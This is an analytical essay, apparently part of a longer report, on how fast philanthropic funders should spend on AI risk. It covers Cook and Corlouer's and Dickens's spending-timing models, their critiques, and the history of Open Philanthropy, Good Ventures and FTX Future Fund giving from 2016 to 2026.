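The rate of return matters too. When another commenter asked about people instead of money, Dickens ran the model with a workforce at 1% of the size it needed and a 20% return on recruiting and training. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan in the model was for everyone to build capacity until 2050, and for about 30% of each decade's labour to go to research after that. This plan is a more extreme form of Ord's 2014 advice to recruit first, and it leaves the world unprepared in the half of cases where AGI comes before 2050.

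Dickens called it a toy model and relied on it only for the conclusion that funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. The model also moves in ten-year steps, so it treats money spent at the start and at the end of a decade alike. That makes it a poor guide for anyone who thinks AGI may arrive within ten years.

### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrived at much higher spending rates. They imagine one funder who controls all the money that donors in effective altruism have set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can spend on research, which covers technical knowledge and skilled researchers as well as safe models, or on influence over the people who build AGI, through personal connections or policy. The model tracks how much money, research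 and influence the funder has. With the two researchers' default inputs, and spending in millions of dollars, these change each year as follows:

change in money = investment growth − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = price factor × (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence

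The small exponents on spending represent steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence. A quarter of the research budget still buys about two-thirds as much research. In Trammell's rule, these exponents correspond to an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence.

Research loses half its value in about 23 years as it goes out of date, while influence loses half in under three. Contacts at one company, for example, are of little use if another company builds AGI. Having influence makes it easier to get more, since people trust those with a good reputation, but influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook and Corlouer represent this competition with a price factor, which they set at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022. It eventually falls to 0.02, when a unit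 of influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence together determine how well prepared the funder is:

preparedness = (0.6 × research^0.3 + 0.4 × influence^0.3)^(1 ÷ 0.3)

This formula makes the two partial substitutes. Extra research can make up for some missing influence, but having both is better than having a lot of one. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve:

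chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − midpoint)))

The curve is nearly flat at low preparedness, so extra work achieves little there. It is steepest at the midpoint and flattens again near certainty. The constant l sets how sharply the curve rises, and the rise is gentler for harder problems. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

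For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives that year by the chance of success at that time, then reduces the result by 2% a year to account for other catastrophes. It adds up the results for all years, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the search can miss the best schedule.

They started the fund at $4 billion, based on an estimate that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion and intended roughly 15% of it for AI risk. They assumed the money was growing by 20% a year and that its growth would slow towards 8.5%, about the historical return on American shares. Cook, who supplied the roughly 40 inputs, wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more".

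### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the actual rate at no more than 3%. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion committed to all causes. If at least a sixth of that commitment was for AI, it spent at most about 2.7% of its AI money that year. The rate would be about 5.4% if the share for AI was only a twelfth.

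The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much this schedule raises the chance of success compared with spending a steady 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. Where the paper's text gives conflicting rates, the table shows the range.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
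| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 6–8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

Earlier AGI dates call for faster spending in nearly every case. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close and the slowest if it is decades away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little extra work hardly helps. With decades available, the fund can grow until it is large enough to reach the steep part. If AGI is eight years away, waiting doesn't help, so the funder has to try at once.

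In their summary, Cook and Corlouer say the best spending schedule improves on a projection of the community's existing behaviour by 15% to 50%. This range doesn't match their own figures, which run from under 2% to about 39%, and another version of the post gives 5% to 35%. These are relative gains. In the case they used to test other inputs, the best schedule gives a success score of about 0.32, so a 15% gain there is about four percentage points. Judging by their results for different starting sums, a funder would need about a third more money to achieve the same gain.

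They also found that the best schedule is usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest, which keeps the fund the same size. With growth of 20%, the interest on $4 billion is $800 million in the first year, so a funder who spent only the interest would still be spending far faster than anyone was in 2022.

The forecast behind the 2040 row gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and 75% by 2060. Its long tail brings the expected wait to about 33 years, so the simple rule with η at 1 gives a first-year spending rate of only 3%. Adding the 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes raises this to between 5% and 6%. Cook and Corlouer get 12% for medium difficulty. The rest of the gap must come from features the simple rule lacks, such as the rising price of influence and the S-shaped curve, which are the parts with the least evidence.

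In late November 2022, Cook added a test that gave nearly every input a range instead of a single value. With these ranges, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. He had run few samples and called the results preliminary. Even so, they are a better guide than any single cell of the table, because nobody knows which cell is right. They support spending about two or three times as fast as the community's estimated rate, a much weaker claim than the 35% in the headline.

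### What moves the answer

If the fund grows more slowly, the best spending rate falls but stays above the community's. A higher discount rate raises the best rate, as do gentler diminishing returns, which let the funder spend more in one year with less waste. If research and influence are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend quickly on influence, which was in shorter supply in 2022. If they are perfect substitutes, almost all the money should go to research.

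Spending should be faster if research is highly parallel, so that existing work opens up more problems for people to tackle side by side. It should also be faster if research is highly serial, so that everyone has to wait for a few people to solve a few problems. Both results are harder to explain than the others. Cook and Corlouer called the serial one more surprising and left it for later work.

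Donors who expect AGI soon sometimes still argue for saving, because they think nobody can do much in the time left and prefer to prepare for the case where it comes late. The model supports this only occasionally. In one example with a median date of 2030, the chance of success starts at 0.1%, other catastrophes are unlikely, and research can largely replace influence. Saving then gives the funder a chance of reaching the steep part of the curve if AGI is late. Conversely, spending early can be better even with a median date of 2050, if nothing can replace influence and its price is rising fast, because the funder can buy it while it is still affordable.

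The 20% growth rate is more questionable than most of the inputs. Much of the past growth came from new wealthy donors, but the model treats all of it as a return on the existing fund, so spending a dollar today also means losing that dollar's share of future growth. New donors may well arrive whether or not earlier ones have saved, which would strengthen the case for spending. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow of new money and doubted that it would change their advice much.

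They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. The omission is harmless if others do very little, but if academics or AI companies do most of the necessary work, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters. They also assume that the funder cannot delay AGI by supporting regulation or hasten it by drawing attention to the technology.

The scale of spending is also a problem. A spending rate of 35% on $4 billion is $1.4 billion a year, more than 17 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer accept that grantmakers had too few staff to vet projects and too few good projects that could absorb a lot of money. But diminishing returns never change in their model, so the funder cannot build up the field first to make large grants easier, and cannot run out of worthwhile projects. One commenter suspected that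 a rapid increase would do harm, for instance by giving effective altruists a reputation for extravagance. The higher rates in the table are therefore best read as a reason to build up the capacity to spend, rather than as a budget for the following year.

### Trammell's criticisms and the fire alarm

The model has an optional phase for what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a clear sign that AGI is a known, short time away. The funder can then rush to spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the warning would last about six months and that funders could use only 10% of their money, because funders might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell their assets in time. They also expected this spending to be less effective than usual, since people might panic and much of the useful research would happen inside a few secretive laboratories.

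With an alarm of this kind, the model's measure of success is 36% higher than without one, or 56% higher if the funder has a year and can use 20% of the money. The prospect of an alarm also makes it best to spend faster beforehand, although it might seem to favour saving. Cook and Corlouer suspect that this prospect works like a larger starting fund, which lets the funder reach the steep part of the success curve.

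Trammell read parts of the post and found an error in this phase. The value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the unit of money. The default exponent for research spending drops from 0.3 to 0.05 when the alarm sounds. If money is counted in millions, a research budget of $100 million buys 100^0.3, or about 4 units of research, before the alarm and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, after it. If money is counted in billions, the same budget is 0.1, which buys 0.5 units before and 0.9 after. The alarm phase is therefore about a third as productive as normal times when money is counted in millions, but nearly twice as productive when it is counted in billions.

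Cook replied that the error does not affect the main results, which assume no alarm. He added that counting in millions at least makes late spending worse, as he intended. He proposed using the same exponent in both phases, with a separate multiplier for the alarm phase's productivity. His November test also used the same returns before and after, so this error should not affect it. The gains of 36% and 56% are less certain, and Cook wrote in a later comment that he had not computed results with a corrected approach. Trammell had offered the error only as an example of the model's mistakes, which he thought were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. He still considered its general approach largely sound for someone who controls the whole budget.

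Trammell's other criticism concerns that last condition. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond, so the problem becomes a game like the one between his two foundations. This partly explains why he had favored slower spending. Cook thought that treating AI funders as one was close enough because they all want to avoid the same catastrophe, but funders who share that goal can still differ in their timelines and their patience. A small donor who believes that AGI is far off and that larger funders are already spending fast enough can have good reason to wait. Trammell allowed that the one-funder assumption might fit AI safety well enough for the model to be the better guide.

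### Spending most after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer's second model replaces money with a broader stock of capacity, which includes skills, people, knowledge and trust. This capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can save it or use it up on "crunching", which is work that helps immediately but loses about 40% of its value each year, such as putting safety measures into current AI systems. In the model, the funder should at first spend no more than about 3% of capacity a year on crunching if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030.

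In every case, the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely date for AGI. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that after the probability of AGI peaks, it declines more slowly than capacity grows, so waiting a little longer is still worthwhile.

The shape of the forecast largely explains this puzzling result. A log-normal curve peaks well before its median. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the most likely single year is around 2027, but a large majority of the probability falls after that. A funder who spends most heavily in the 2030s does so after the peak but before the median. The result is therefore not absurd, but it depends on capacity continuing to grow by 20% or more a year. The curve also assigns almost no chance to AGI arriving in the first year or two,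 and Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a forecast with more weight there would call for faster spending at the start.

### What a better forecast is worth

Because the best spending rate depends heavily on the date of AGI, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much funders could gain from better forecasts. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, to a longer one from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. If a funder went from being nearly certain of the longer forecast to being nearly certain of the short one, and changed the spending schedule to match, the chance of success would rise by about 40%. The opposite change would raise it by about 20%. His worked example gives 35% instead of 40%, and the model of capacity gives 45% and 18% respectively.

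These figures apply only when a funder switches completely from one forecast to the other. If a study has a one-in-ten chance of converting a funder from the longer forecast to the short one, and otherwise changes nothing, its expected benefit is about 4%. Cook found almost no gain from shifting the probability of the short forecast by less than ten percentage points. Even going from 40% to 60% makes little difference, because a funder who takes both forecasts seriously already has a spending schedule that does fairly well under either.

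The headline figures imply that funders lose more by wrongly expecting AGI late than by wrongly expecting it early. But Cook also wrote that people who are very confident of short timelines have the most to gain from checking, especially if safety is hard. He did not reconcile the two claims, so it is less clear which mistake is worse. His practical advice does not depend on the answer, because he thought the community was spending too slowly even for the longer forecast. If he was right, a donor in 2022 could support faster spending without first settling when AGI would arrive.

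### Later dates and less money

The inputs to all these models are from 2021 and 2022, and some were soon outdated. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AGI forecasts made by several independent methods have also moved earlier. Cook said he hoped to write a follow-up assuming less money and shorter timelines. In his model, a poorer funder should save for longer to reach the steep part of the success curve, but a funder who expects AGI sooner should usually spend faster.

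Dickens's 2021 model gives money some value after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer's gives it none. Cook guessed that capital would most likely be useless by then, which favours giving more aggressively. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises the possibility that, if AI improves slowly enough, funders could pay for AI systems to do safety research during the transition.

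A simpler and more recent model comes from Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, who wanted to know how fast to give away money he had earned at a technology start-up. He assumes that it will be useless after a "singularity", and that if he knew the date he would give the same amount every year until then. With five years left he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and with ten years left, 10%. If the two are equally likely, he follows each plan with half the money, which means giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. In general,

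share of starting wealth to give in year T = sum, over every possible date t from T onwards, of (probability of t ÷ t)

With a median of seven years, this comes to about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

Dividing the money between plans gives a lot of weight to the earliest dates. In the example with five or ten years, the expected wait is 7.5 years, so a donor with η at 1 should start by giving 13.3% a year, not 15%, and drop to 6.7% after five years. For a log-normal forecast with a median of seven years, the expected wait is longer than seven years, so the first-year rate is below 14%. Dickens also leaves out investment returns. A commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* considered this a serious omission, given how much some AI funds had earned. Dickens answered that he normally assumes a real return of 5%, which would hardly change the result,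 and that high past returns are no reason to expect high returns in future. He recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, since every year that passes without a singularity changes the forecast.

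## What funders did from 2019 to the collapse of FTX

Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders were giving away at most 3% a year of the money meant for AI risk. This low rate could reflect patient philanthropy, but funders also give slowly when they have too few staff, know of too few good projects, or have recently become much richer. The reasons funders stated when they set their budgets help distinguish these explanations.

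The best-documented case is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended which grants it should make and wrote publicly about how much to give each year.

### Why Good Ventures held money back

*Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016) described an annual budget of 5% of the available capital, a share Karnofsky expected to raise at some point. It also described a benchmark from 2015, under which a grant should look better than giving the same money in cash to some of the world's poorest people. Cash transfers can absorb very large sums at almost any time, so a saved dollar could always do at least that much good later.

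Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating over $100 million of grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. That was still well short of its 5% budget, so the budget was not limiting its giving. Open Philanthropy had chosen a small percentage because it was still learning and building up its staff.

By the end of 2016, Karnofsky thought the benchmark was probably too low. A dollar saved today adds to the money left at the very end, so a grant should do more good than the last dollar Good Ventures will ever give. He imagined four ways in which that last dollar might turn out to be five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy might come to put much more weight on the far future, or on animals. A cause such as AI risk or pandemics might become able to use billions of dollars. Or something nobody had thought of might turn up. If each has an independent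 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^4 = 34%

Since 0.34 × 5 is 1.7, saving beats giving to the top charities even if the saved dollar does no good in the other 66% of cases. The 10% figures were illustrative. At 5% each, the product falls to about 0.93, and saving still wins narrowly, but only because the money could go to cash transfers if nothing better appeared. Karnofsky called his conclusion a "very tentative, unstable guess".

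AI was therefore partly a reason to save. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but had so far found few good grants to make. He thought that in several years transformative AI might look more clearly imminent and there might be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy was trying to build the field that would do the work. A 10% chance over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, so on that forecast waiting a short time carried little risk of acting too late.

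He recommended giving GiveWell's charities $50 million, about the same as the year before, although the argument taken alone implied giving them as little as possible. His view a year earlier had implied giving them as much as possible. The difference could exceed $100 million a year, and he thought that charities and other donors could not plan around a funder who switched between the two. He was also uncomfortable with giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save for speculative projects on AI.

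All this happened nearly three years before MacAskill's post on the hinge of history, so the post cannot be why Good Ventures began by saving. Karnofsky's reasoning is close to what Founders Pledge later called exogenous learning, the hope that better opportunities will be found. But he expected to save for decades at most, because Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes.

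### Level giving in 2019 and 2020

Going into 2018, Open Philanthropy wrote that it still had a great deal of work to do on "the planned trajectory of our giving". It recommended over $200 million of grants in each of 2019 and 2020. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky explained that it would hold its giving at the current level while it built teams to evaluate past grants, compare causes and examine its own most debatable beliefs.

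Open Philanthropy chose to examine first the belief that transformative AI might well arrive within a couple of decades. That is close to the empirical question in the hinge debate, since MacAskill and his critics disagreed partly about what AI would do this century. But Karnofsky wanted the answer to divide the capital between causes. He thought it "reasonably likely" that more than half would eventually go to improving the long-run future, and the research on AI would help settle that. He did not present the research as a way of deciding how fast to spend.

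In 2020, Open Philanthropy directly studied how fast to spend, but only for what it then called "near-termist" causes, such as global health. *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky 2020) describes a model that its staff built to run many simulations of spending and saving. The model covered how quickly grants get worse as a funder makes more of them in one year, how quickly opportunities disappear as the world improves, how fast other donors increase their giving, and how much the investments earn. Most of these quantities also appear in Trammell's and Founders Pledge's work.

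In the modelling, a wide range of spending levels came out almost equally good. Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster, other things being equal, so Open Philanthropy chose $100 million, a round number at the top of the range.

Open Philanthropy described no such calculation for AI risk. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed new reports on when transformative AI might arrive and, separately, the spending model for near-termist causes. Combining the reports with the spending model would have produced something like Dickens's model, which appeared in 2021.

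The yearly reports for 2019 to 2022 list the main recipients of AI grants but give no total. In 2019 and 2020 the recipients included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on AI safety), the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with a five-year grant. Such long grants make yearly totals uneven, because Open Philanthropy often counts the whole sum in the first year.

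A shortage of staff also held back the AI work, partly because Open Philanthropy chose to make hiring a relatively low priority in its plans for 2020. In hindsight, Berger judged that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks.

### Rising wealth and a lower bar in 2021

In 2021 the total doubled to over $400 million. Alexander Berger became co-chief executive that June and oversaw the work on global health. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, he and Karnofsky said they aimed to double the total again in 2022 and to reach three times the 2021 level by 2025. The report mentions Karnofsky's series on the most important century only in a list of staff publications.

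Nearly all of the year's growth went to GiveWell's charities, whose allocation rose from $100 million to $300 million. Whatever the reason for it, the doubling in the total was mainly a decision about malaria nets, vaccines and malnutrition rather than AI.

Open Philanthropy explained that decision in unusual detail. It measured grants against the benefit of an extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. It assumed that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone 100 times poorer, so giving cash to very poor people scored about 100. GiveWell's best unfunded opportunities scored about 1,000, and from 2019 Open Philanthropy used that figure as a rough bar. It reasoned that money for anything below the bar could do more good in another year or another programme.

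A richer funder can go further down its list of possible grants, so its bar should fall. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy reported that shares had raised its available assets and that it also expected more giving from others, partly because of the cryptocurrency boom ("Yes, that is weird, we know"). It now expected GiveWell's charities to receive about twice as much in future as it would have guessed in 2019. It used an η of 0.375 for these charities, which means that their returns diminish slowly. Doubling the money then lowers the value of the last dollar by

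1 − 2^−0.375 = 23%

GiveWell had also found more good opportunities than expected, which was a reason to raise the bar. Overall, Open Philanthropy lowered the bar for GiveWell's charities by about 20%, although the number stayed near 1,000 because it had also decided to value saving lives more.

Another result was that a funder who wants to spend everything within about 50 years should give such charities roughly 9% of its assets a year. The deadline explains only part of that rate, since under Trammell's rule, with η at 1 and no discounting, a funder with 50 years would start at 2%. Open Philanthropy also expected opportunities to get worse as the world got better, and under its model, the best schedule gave fewer dollars each year. In Trammell's terms, such a schedule is best only if opportunities decline faster than the investments grow.

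We can therefore infer little about AI from the 9% figure. A fall in child deaths leaves fewer lives that can be saved cheaply, but there is no similar reason to expect opportunities in AI safety to shrink as the new field grows. Open Philanthropy restricted the analysis to helping people in the near term and did not try to use one common measure for the far future.

Even GiveWell's money did not all go out at once. Axios reported in *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) that GiveWell had previously had more good uses for money than it could fund, but now planned to carry about $110 million into later years. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) quotes GiveWell as saying that it expected to find opportunities over the next few years that were much more cost-effective than those still unfunded. GiveWell deliberately chose to wait, but only for a few years and for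 practical reasons. Berger also announced a tentative plan to give GiveWell's charities $500 million in each of the next two years.

### The talk of a funding surplus

Around this time, many people in effective altruism came to believe that they had more money than they could use well. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, including $22.5 billion from Good Ventures and $16.5 billion from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and yearly giving by about 21%.

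He put yearly giving at $420 million and called this "just over 1%" of the $46 billion in committed capital, though it is closer to 0.9%. The estimate of giving dated from early 2020 and relied on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019, while the estimate of capital dated from July 2021, after a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrency. In early 2020 he had thought that longtermist donors were giving about 3% of their capital a year. Most of the apparent drop reflects rising asset prices rather than a decision to save.

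To illustrate the surplus, the author compared the income from the money with the cost of employing people to use it. If the movement had 2,500 people in 2015 and donors employed 30% of them at $100,000 each, the annual cost would be $75 million. A $10 billion fund can pay out 2% a year forever, or $200 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million. With 7,500 people and $50 billion in 2021, the cost rises to $225 million and the income to $1 billion, so the surplus is $775 million.

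This explains why the author thought money mattered less than it had, and people who could invent, run or assess large projects mattered more. An extra person in one of those roles could release millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested. But the calculation leaves out people outside the movement whom donors could pay, such as academics, and it assumes that donors want to keep their capital forever, which Moskovitz and Tuna did not want to do. The author noted that spending the money over 30 years could double the yearly income, which makes the surplus larger.

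The author drew on the patient philanthropy debate here. He wrote that even people fairly sympathetic to patience thought donors should give more than 1% a year, and that the median suggestion from leaders of the movement in a 2020 survey was 3%. The low rate of giving moved him slightly towards giving now, but he regarded it as weak evidence because the quality of particular grants also matters.

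His warnings about the estimate proved more useful than its total. He wrote that the figure could be wrong by $10 billion, that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%", and that its founders could not sell much of their stake without pushing down the price. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from later that year, allows for an error of up to a factor of five in either direction.

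Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund was much more clearly connected to the debate, since it grew out of research that Trammell and MacAskill had prompted. But it could hardly account for the surplus. 80,000 Hours expected about $0.8 billion from all of Founders Pledge's members, counting only a quarter of what they had pledged. Even if all of that had gone into the fund, it would have held less than 2% of the $46 billion.

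### The Future Fund

FTX's founders were giving only millions of dollars a year in mid-2021. Most of their wealth was in shares they could not easily sell, and they had not yet created a foundation. Bankman-Fried said he meant to give most of his money away, with a focus on protecting the future. He soon became a major funder of work on pandemics and AI risk through the FTX Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy.

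The Future Fund's arrival changed what other funders were willing to pay for. Berger (2024) recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. If so much money is coming, the last dollar spent on catastrophic risks will do less good, and a funder has less reason to save its own. Similarly, in Trammell's model of two foundations, one spends sooner because it expects the other to pay for the later years. Open Philanthropy did not cite Trammell, and may simply have thought that money had become less scarce.

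Open Philanthropy helped to pay for Wytham Abbey, a building near Oxford where people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops and conferences. Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments at the time had made money look more abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. After FTX collapsed, the purchase would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell. Berger regretted the harm to the movement's reputation, but not that the grant looked worse afterwards. He thought that if a funder's expected money halved and all its earlier grants still met the bar, it had been spending too cautiously.

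Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its total grants roughly tripled. The number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled, so each handled, on average, more than three times as much money.

Berger gives one reason for this growth unrelated to the Future Fund. He estimated that the set of projects good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year as more people entered the field. Three years at that rate would multiply it by about 3.4, roughly half of the sevenfold rise. A lower bar for funding might account for some of the rest, but his estimate is too rough to show how much.

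A change in Karnofsky's view of AI probably doesn't explain the growth either. In 2016 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and in his 2021 series he gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, the same date. He had better evidence by then, but his published estimate had hardly changed.

### The fall in assets in 2022

A falling stock market reduced Open Philanthropy's assets months before FTX failed. In July 2022, Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy cut the planned $500 million for GiveWell's charities to $350 million and raised its funding bar from about 1,000 to between 1,100 and 1,200.

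They explained the cut by imagining a list of every grant the funder could make in the next 50 years, ranked by cost-effectiveness. The funder sets aside money for each grant, starting with the best, until the money runs out, and the last grant funded sets the bar. When assets fall, the money runs out higher up the list, so the bar rises. Their rough model of this process suggested spending 8–10% of the remaining assets each year, but again only the assets meant for causes like GiveWell's.

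A higher bar affects some causes much more than others. In their example, a charity that distributes mosquito nets scores 1,100 on its first $10 million and 1,000 on the next, because it can move to a slightly less needy area. A charity that researches malaria treatments scores 2,000 and then 500, because it soon runs out of suitable scientists. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the net charity loses half its funding and the research charity loses nothing.

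Berger later applied the same reasoning to catastrophic risks, where he thought some grants were far above the bar and others far below it. A fall in the share price should therefore reduce funding for AI work less than funding for mosquito nets. The results for 2022 fit this. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reported over $650 million of grants, about $150 million short of the plan a year earlier to double grantmaking. The cut to GiveWell's charities was also $150 million, while longtermist grants grew.

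Within nine months, GiveWell had also gone from carrying money forward for lack of good uses to expecting a large shortage of money. It was on course to find at least $600 million of good opportunities for 2022, compared with the $430 million that Open Philanthropy had expected. Berger felt partly responsible, because he thought some donors had held back after hearing about the planned $500 million. He and his wife had been saving in a charitable fund for an exceptional opportunity, much as MacAskill had suggested small donors might. They decided to give half of the fund to GiveWell's recommendations that year.

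Berger also gave the clearest explanation of why longtermist spending had been low. It had been "limited mostly by the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". Through 2022, about 30% of all Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to longtermist work. If half of the capital was meant for such work, as Karnofsky had thought reasonably likely, the other half was being spent more than twice as fast. In effect, Open Philanthropy was being patient with its longtermist money, but it attributed this to a shortage of things to fund rather than a belief that later people would have more influence.

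### After FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund. Some of its grantees had hired staff or made plans expecting money that never arrived, and others had to return money. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for support and helped some of them.

According to Berger, the collapse also cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of the total that donors would spend on catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacked clear data, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt had done, so that halving the money in a field doubles the good done by the next dollar. Projects that the Future Fund would have paid for now needed another funder.

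After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants on catastrophic risks and for a time made no new commitments in that area. The loss of FTX's money had left better projects in need of funding, which could be a reason to spend more immediately. But it also made Open Philanthropy's remaining money more valuable in later years, and Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen by almost half during 2022. Berger added that he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some of the spending in the FTX years.

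The pause ended early in 2023. When Berger described it a year later, he did not connect it with any change of view about AI or the importance of the present. The fall in assets and the loss of the Future Fund are enough to explain the pause.

These events also show why a spending rate is a poor measure of a funder's patience. Open Philanthropy's grants rose by more than 60% in 2022 while its assets fell by almost half, so the share of its year-end assets that it gave away roughly tripled. By that measure it had become far less patient, but in the same year it scaled back its plans and raised its bar for making grants.

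## What funders did from 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy resumed new commitments on catastrophic risks in early 2023, after the pause that followed the collapse of FTX. It committed only about $50 million to technical research on AI safety in 2024, but more than tripled that in 2025. In his annual reports, Alexander Berger, by then its only chief executive, explained both the slow spending in 2024 and the increase in 2025. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to show that it worked for many donors and not only for Good Ventures.

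### Good Ventures approaches its target

For most of a decade, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants for the money Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give. By 2024 it had nearly caught up. In its report on that year, Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving at which the couple would give away their whole fortune within their lifetimes. Tuna gives the same account in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

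Published figures allow a rough estimate of that rate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, and that over $200 million of this came from other donors. That leaves about $800 million from Good Ventures. In 2024, other donors supplied about 15% of a total of roughly $670 million, which leaves about $570 million. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. At a real return of 5%, that would last about 43 years at the 2024 level of giving and about 20 years at the 2025 level. For a couple in their early forties, the 2024 level fits a plan to spend down over a lifetime, while the 2025 level is faster than such a plan requires. A change in the value of Moskovitz's shares could alter either estimate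 a lot.

In June 2024, as it neared its target, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few sub-causes that together received less than 5% of its yearly grants. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term, but it planned to keep increasing its giving to the ones it kept. The areas it left or declined reportedly included wild animal welfare, farmed shrimp welfare, and whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. Moskovitz said that every cause used some of his finite energy, and that he found it harder to spend on work he was not convinced by.

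Berger said that Open Philanthropy would now need a stronger case before recommending a grant that drew on the couple's limited attention. He also called relying on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. The donors had the money, so the constraint in this case was which grants they were willing to endorse.

Good Ventures was also reluctant to fund some right-of-centre AI policy groups. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team replied that this mattered little, because other donors had millions of dollars ready for such groups and few promising ones had applied. A critic answered that Open Philanthropy did not know many of the people who could do the work, and that founders would hesitate to start a group that the largest funder would not support. Both could be right, since there may have been few applicants because founders expected a refusal. In October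 2025, Good Ventures said it was open again to funding work on the moral status of AI, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy groups case by case. These decisions changed what Good Ventures would fund much more than how fast it spent.

### A slow year and a fast one

Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024. He attributed this mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and to disappointing results from earlier grants for technical research. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more productive. About half of that year's spending on technical AI safety went to better tests of what AI agents can do. Governments and AI companies already used some of these tests to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic.

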